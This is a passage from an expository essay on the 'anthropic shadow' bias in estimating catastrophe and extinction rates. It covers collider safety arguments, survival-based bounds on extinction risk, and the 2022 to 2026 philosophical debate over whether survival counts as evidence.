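Ćirković and colleagues accepted that this evidence reduces the bias, but thought the rates astronomers inferred from it were much less certain than desirable. Estimates still vary considerably. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list one threatening supernova per 100 million years and one gamma-ray burst per 170 million, while ÓhÉigeartaigh gives an interval of 250 to 500 million years for such events in Earth's vicinity. The rates are uncertain partly because it is hard to decide how close an explosion must be to pose a threat. That depends on radiation and the atmosphere, so a better count of distant explosions would not settle it. At any of these rates, we should expect a quiet million years with or without selection. The paper mentions solar flares only briefly, as events that may also leave traces in ice.

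### Vacuum decay and particle colliders

The paper's example of an event with no survivors (Q = 0) is vacuum decay, one of the feared collider disasters. Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that collider experiments must be safe. They pointed out that cosmic rays strike Earth's atmosphere and the Moon with far more energy than any near-future collider could produce, and both bodies have lasted about 4.5 billion years.

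This argument has two steps. The first is to infer from the survival of Earth and the Moon that natural collisions almost never cause a disaster. The second is to compare the number of natural collisions with the much smaller number in a collider. If the natural risk is, say, one in 10⁵⁰ per year, even a tenfold increase hardly matters.

Ćirković and colleagues accepted the second step but rejected the first. Vacuum decay anywhere near us would have left nobody to notice it, so they considered any estimate based on the survival of Earth and the Moon "completely unreliable". They found the same error in the 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, because the study relied partly on the age of the solar system.

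Without the first step, the comparison limits only the collider's risk relative to the natural risk. Suppose that vacuum decay sterilized a typical region every 10,000 years, the rate Tegmark and Bostrom had imagined, and that a collider added a thousandth as many dangerous collisions as nature. The added risk would be one in 10 million per year, which is not negligible when everyone could die. The 2010 paper therefore relies on Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation from Earth's late formation, which limits the natural rate itself.

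The same objection is much weaker against black holes and strangelets, the other two collider fears, because the planets and old stars that Tegmark and Bostrom examined are still intact. They did note that a collapsing planet might throw out particles that destroyed its neighbours, in which case Earth could only ever have intact neighbours. Planets around other stars help with this problem, because astronomers see them pass in front of their stars and so know that they have not collapsed. Old stars also help, because a star's gravity would capture such particles more readily than a planet's. And if the destruction spread from system to system more slowly than light, we would see growing dark regions in the sky. Vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, so every star we can see would look intact whether such decay was common or rare.

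### A bound on all natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of, from how long humanity has lasted. They used the same survival formula as Tegmark and Bostrom, here for t years at a constant extinction rate of μ per year:

P(survival to t) = e^(−μt)

They took 200,000 years as a cautious age for *Homo sapiens* and compared each rate with 10⁻⁸ per year, a rate so low that survival is almost certain. Our survival is a tenth as probable at a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year as at the low rate, and a millionth as probable at 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the annual risk is probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. These are likelihoods, so someone who already strongly believed in a high rate would need to combine them with that prior belief.

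The bounds tighten with a longer record. The probable limit becomes 1 in 137,000 if the record starts with human-like fossils in Morocco, dated to about 315,000 years ago, and 1 in 870,000 if it covers the 2 million years of the genus *Homo*. The bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined, so they do not apply to nuclear weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh also relays a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilization may be fragile to threats that earlier humans could withstand.

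Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether observation selection undermines the result. A species takes time to reach the stage where it can date fossils, which they called "observerhood", so any species that can ask about its extinction rate must already have survived for a while. To correct for this, they calculated the likelihood of each extinction rate given that humans had reached observerhood without first going extinct. This correction uses a version of the conditional likelihood, and Thomas later objected to it.

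Their simplest model treats observerhood as a single lucky step that can happen in any year with the same small probability. The correction turns out to have a ceiling. As the step becomes ever more improbable, the likelihood approaches

(1 + μt) e^(−μt)

and the two limits loosen only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. If extinction usually came quickly, the few species that reached observerhood would be those that got there unusually fast, and they would look back on a short past. With a typical survival time of 1,000 years and a step that normally takes a million, the average observer would appear after only about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high rate.

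Two further models let the chance of the step rise over time, or require several steps in a row. With a few steps the result is much the same, but the bias grows as early observers become less likely. In the last model, observerhood takes a fixed time τ, with no exceptions, and the likelihood becomes

e^(−μ(t − τ))

Only the years after τ count. If τ is 195,000 years, our record amounts to 5,000 years of evidence, and the bounds nearly vanish.

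Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected the fixed-time model as implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). They argued that anyone who explains our survival by such luck should allow at least a similar chance that observers could appear early. They also pointed to art and advanced tools in Africa from as long as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

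The archaeological argument is weaker than the mathematical one. It shows that the timing of one early stage varied widely, but the people who made those tools were very far from dating fossils. The bounds depend on the chance that a human species could have learned to date fossils within perhaps 10,000 or 20,000 years, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

Extinction rates of other species provide a check that largely avoids observer selection, since most of those extinctions would not have prevented our species from appearing. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or one per 560,000 years. The typical species of hominin, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, lasted 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. These rates are well below the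 limit of 1 in 87,000. They do not clearly support the limit of 1 in 870,000, which comes from the survival of a genus, and a genus can outlast many of its species.

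## The dispute over whether the bias is real, 2022 to 2026

Suppose that a planet has been through 11 periods, and that each eruption has probability Q = 0.1 of leaving survivors. Geologists find one eruption on record, which their ancestors survived, so the observed rate is 1/11 per period. For simplicity, suppose the true rate is either 1/11, which matches the record, or 1/2, which is 5.5 times higher.

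The chance of surviving with exactly one eruption on record is 11 × P × (1 − P)¹⁰ × 0.1, and the chance of surviving at all is (1 − 0.9P)¹¹. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance of this record given survival.

| | P = 1/2 | P = 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| One eruption on record, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
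| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree over whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence. People who take survival for granted use the conditional likelihood in the middle row and conclude that eruptions are probably far more common than their record suggests. If survival counts as evidence, the joint likelihood in the bottom row applies, and the estimate stays at the observed rate.

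### Counting survival as evidence

Toby Crisford argued that they may in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2022. He imagined catastrophes that never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate implies, just as survivors do. But they have no reason to correct their estimate. Once they have counted the catastrophes, the colour of the sky adds no information about the rate, because the chance that all of them left the sky blue depends only on how many there were. With one catastrophe and the numbers above, that chance is 0.1 at either rate.

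So a defender of the bias has to show that survivors' records understate the rate of catastrophes on average, and also explain why death differs from a green sky. One answer is that nobody should be surprised to exist, since nobody could have observed the alternative.

Crisford tested this answer with a game of Russian roulette. You choose at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If you have learned nothing from surviving about which gun you hold, you should be equally willing to keep it or swap it for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who swap survive both about one time in 1,000, because they must use the dangerous gun once. People who disregarded their own planet's quiet past could make the same mistake when choosing between planets.

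Crisford also appealed to the view that the fine-tuning of physical constants for life is evidence of many universes. That view makes no sense if existence is never surprising. This argument is weaker because some philosophers, including Roger White, reject the view anyway.

Thomas reached the same conclusion in 2024 with a more careful argument. In his first example, Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its bias. Jacob's dog sometimes barks at heads, but today it stays silent. Jacob can ignore the dog for the same reason that people under a blue sky can ignore the sky. Thomas then imagines Earth and Mars with one inhabitant each per generation. Eruptions threaten only Earth. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill, his contemporary on Mars, studies Earth's record.

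Jill, unlike Jack, could have discovered that Earth was dead, so any effect of the anthropic shadow should make their estimates differ. But they can share all the relevant evidence: how eruptions work, the value of Q, Earth's whole history, and the fact that both of them exist. The only other thing Jack knows is that he is Jack. Given the shared evidence, each could be either Jack or Jill whatever the eruption rate, and Thomas sees no reason why a high rate should make either possibility more likely, so their estimates should agree.

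The step from Jacob to Jill is easier to dispute than the step from Jill to Jack. Unlike Jacob's coin, eruptions on Earth affect how many people exist. Under SSA (reasoning as a random member of your reference class), someone who at first doesn't know who they are, and then learns that they are Jill, should shift towards histories with few people. Thomas acknowledges this, but responds that people who know the chance of an event should normally set their confidence equal to that chance, and that the event's later effect on the population is no reason to give up this rule. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this effectively rejects SSA. The case of Jack and Jill therefore won't persuade a committed supporter of SSA that the observed rate is right, though it should persuade them that Jack has no special reason to correct it.

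Thomas also attributes the mistaken correction to base-rate neglect. A negative test is strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but a patient who was almost certainly ill beforehand may still be ill. In the opening example, the odds after learning of survival are 281 to 1 for the low rate, 1/11. The record then favours the high rate by 3.9 to 1, which only reduces those odds to 72 to 1. Starting with the record gives 72 to 1 for the low rate immediately, and learning of survival then changes nothing.

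Thomas makes a similar point by changing the story of Eddington's net. If someone designed the net to hold every fish in this pond, its large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. He thinks Jack's existence resembles the designed net, because whether Jack exists depends on how dangerous Earth is.

### Two earlier studies recalculated

Thomas applied the same reasoning to two studies that had tried to correct for the bias. Tegmark and Bostrom had used Earth's late formation to argue in 2005 that vacuum decay strikes less than once every 2.5 billion years, at 95% confidence. Thomas objected that this leaves out the more basic fact that no decay has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. If decays come once every τ billion years on average, the chance of that is

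e^(−13.7/τ)

which falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5. The limit becomes 4.5 billion years instead of 2.5 billion. At 99% confidence the same formula gives about 3 billion years, compared with 1.6 billion in the original.

Thomas had two objections to the correction for observerhood that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made in 2019. Humans are more likely to reach that stage if the extinction rate is low, so reaching it is already evidence about the rate. And we know that humans have reached it by now, not merely that they do so at some point. With all of this included, the likelihood of an extinction rate μ is

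F(t) × e^(−μt)

where F(t) is the chance that a species which survives for t years has become able to study its past by then. F(t) doesn't depend on μ, so it cancels when you compare rates, and the uncorrected limits return.

This matters mainly for the fixed-time model, where the correction had nearly wiped them out.

### Taking survival for granted

The statistician Jonas Moss made the clearest case for the conditional likelihood in the comments under *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Moss called the joint likelihood the bird's-eye view and the conditional one the worm's-eye view. Suppose someone outside the universe generates worlds until the sky in one stays blue, and shows you only that world. You should then treat the blue sky as given, because you would never have seen a green one. Moss thought survivors are in the same position.

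The mathematics is correct for the procedure Moss described. Crisford replied that the procedure guarantees you a world to observe, which real history does not. If there is only one world and everyone in it dies, there is no other world to observe.

Moss was not persuaded by the two-gun example at first, and found it obvious that a surviving player learns nothing about which gun they hold. Moss's mind changed on considering whether the player should fire again, since that decision requires treating death as a real possibility. It seemed incoherent to Moss to treat survival as certain when estimating the danger but as uncertain when acting on the estimate. Moss withdrew the argument but remained "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence".

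Will Howard's objection, in the discussion of Thomas's paper, also concerned decisions. A player draws balls from a jar, replacing each one, and dies if a ball is red. After many rounds, the player must choose between another draw and a fixed 10% chance of death. Everyone who gets this far has seen no red balls, whatever the jar contains. Howard therefore thought that survivors would always choose to draw, and that they would do better to keep their original opinion of the jar.

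Howard then simulated the game and withdrew the objection. Players with dangerous jars who reach the choice do have a misleading record, but very few of them reach it. If half the jars are 1% red and the other half 20% red, then after 20 rounds about 71 players with safe jars are left for every one with a dangerous jar, and Bayes's rule gives the same odds. A player with very good prior reasons to think the jar dangerous could still refuse to draw, but so could someone who had watched the same draws in safety.

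Burock (2025) makes a related argument in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, a more general critique of anthropic reasoning. Burock holds that "I observe" is a precondition of any inquiry and so cannot help to decide between theories. If a forest holds a pack of either five wolves or ten, and someone who would have shown you a wolf in either case shows you one, you learn nothing about the size of the pack. This is correct, but it depends on there being a wolf to show in either case. If the alternative were that the forest is probably empty, seeing a wolf would be good evidence against it, and a high rate of lethal catastrophes is a hypothesis of that kind.

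The same choice arises over the origin of life. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, argues that if life is very rare in any single history of the universe, its existence supports theories in which many histories are real, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Baxter says this conclusion depends on treating the existence of life as evidence rather than assuming it from the start.

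Some people still use the anthropic shadow. On LessWrong, akarlin (2025), in *[Crosspost] Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, applied the idea to world politics, and one commenter compared it to belief in magic. Ćirković and colleagues appear not to have published a reply to Crisford or Thomas.

### What would bring the bias back

The critics' case is strongest if Earth is the only inhabited planet. Jessica Taylor showed in 2023 that SSA and its rival SIA, which favours hypotheses with more observers, then both reject the bias. In Taylor's example, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the two figures are equally plausible beforehand. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if anyone survives. Someone alive after the war should favour the lower danger by odds of 0.90 to 0.01, or 90 to 1. SSA and SIA differ only when the possible worlds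 that fit the evidence have different populations, and here every world with survivors has two billion people.

With more than one planet, SIA and SSA give different answers. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Finnveden considered two planets that each have people in an initial period and then face the same risk of catastrophe, either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability. If you are alive in the second period, SIA gives the higher risk a probability of 0.357, the same as with one planet, while SSA gives 0.385. Ignoring survival would leave the probability at 0.5, so most of the evidence from survival remains even under SSA. With a very large number of planets, the SSA figure rises only to 0.413.

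The economist Philip Trammell replied that the gap comes from the doomsday argument, because if worlds tend to end early, a larger share of all observers live early, and under SSA people in the first period therefore lean towards the higher risk. This lean disappears in the second period if there is only one planet, since the people who reach it know how many people their universe contains. If there are two planets, some of it remains because they don't know whether their neighbours survived.

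The choice of reference class matters more over 11 periods. Suppose that a vast number of planets share the same unknown eruption rate, either 1/2 or 1/11, and that each has the same number of people in every period it survives. For someone in period 11 with one eruption on record, the odds are:

| Rule | Odds |
|---|---|
| SIA | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |
| SSA, class of everyone up to period 11 | 13 to 1 for 1/11 |
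| SSA, class of everyone who ever lives | 8 to 1 for 1/11 |
| SSA, class of people in period 11 only | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |

The paper's correction applies only with the narrowest reference class. Everyone in that class lives on a planet that survived 11 periods, whichever rate is true, so their survival is not evidence about the rate. Finnveden and Trammell agreed that such a class would produce a real anthropic shadow, and that the 2010 paper never argues for using one.

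In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford had already called this class arbitrary and hard to define. To include observers on other planets at the "same" point in history, you must decide whether that means 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants developed language. He also argued that the bias, like the doomsday argument, fails Bostrom's own robustness test, although the bias needs an unusually narrow class and the doomsday argument an unusually broad one.

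Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give another reason to avoid narrow reference classes, although they write about the origin of life rather than catastrophes. Their method multiplies the chance that someone exactly like you exists by the chance of picking that person from the reference class. For the early start of life on Earth, this gives one factor for anybody existing, one for our living at the present time, and one for the date when life began. With a million habitable planets, the first factor hardly varies unless life is extremely improbable, so it has little influence, but the second still matters. They argue that the choice of class makes no real difference if the class is at least as broad as the question, and that a narrower one gives wrong answers. By that standard, people in period 11 seem too narrow a class for a question about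 how many planets reach that period.

These objections are less decisive for Earth's distant past than for the toy models, which have people in every period. No people existed 100 million years ago. If observers appear only in period 11, then "everyone up to period 11" and "people in period 11" are the same class, and an ordinary choice of class gives 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. A supporter of SSA who believes in many inhabited planets can therefore defend the bias for catastrophes before humans evolved without choosing an unusual class. The defence weakens if observers sometimes appear much earlier on other planets, or if the class includes the animals that lived through those periods. It also gives little support for a bias in the case of Toba, because people already existed then.

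It also requires all the planets to share one unknown rate. Finnveden noted that if the universe contains both dangerous and safe planets, SSA and SIA agree again, because survivors are mostly on the safe ones. If half the planets in the opening example had the higher rate and half had the lower, 72 out of every 73 planets with the observed record would have the lower rate. Eruption and impact rates presumably vary a good deal, since they depend on a planet's geology and on the asteroids around its star. To the extent that they vary, survival is evidence that Earth is one of the safer planets.

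Vacuum decay is a better case for the bias, because its rate would follow from physical laws that hold everywhere. If the universe is vast and SSA is correct, our survival is only weak evidence against a high rate, and the limit to use is Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion years. If our survival counts fully as evidence, the limit to use is Thomas's 4.5 billion years.
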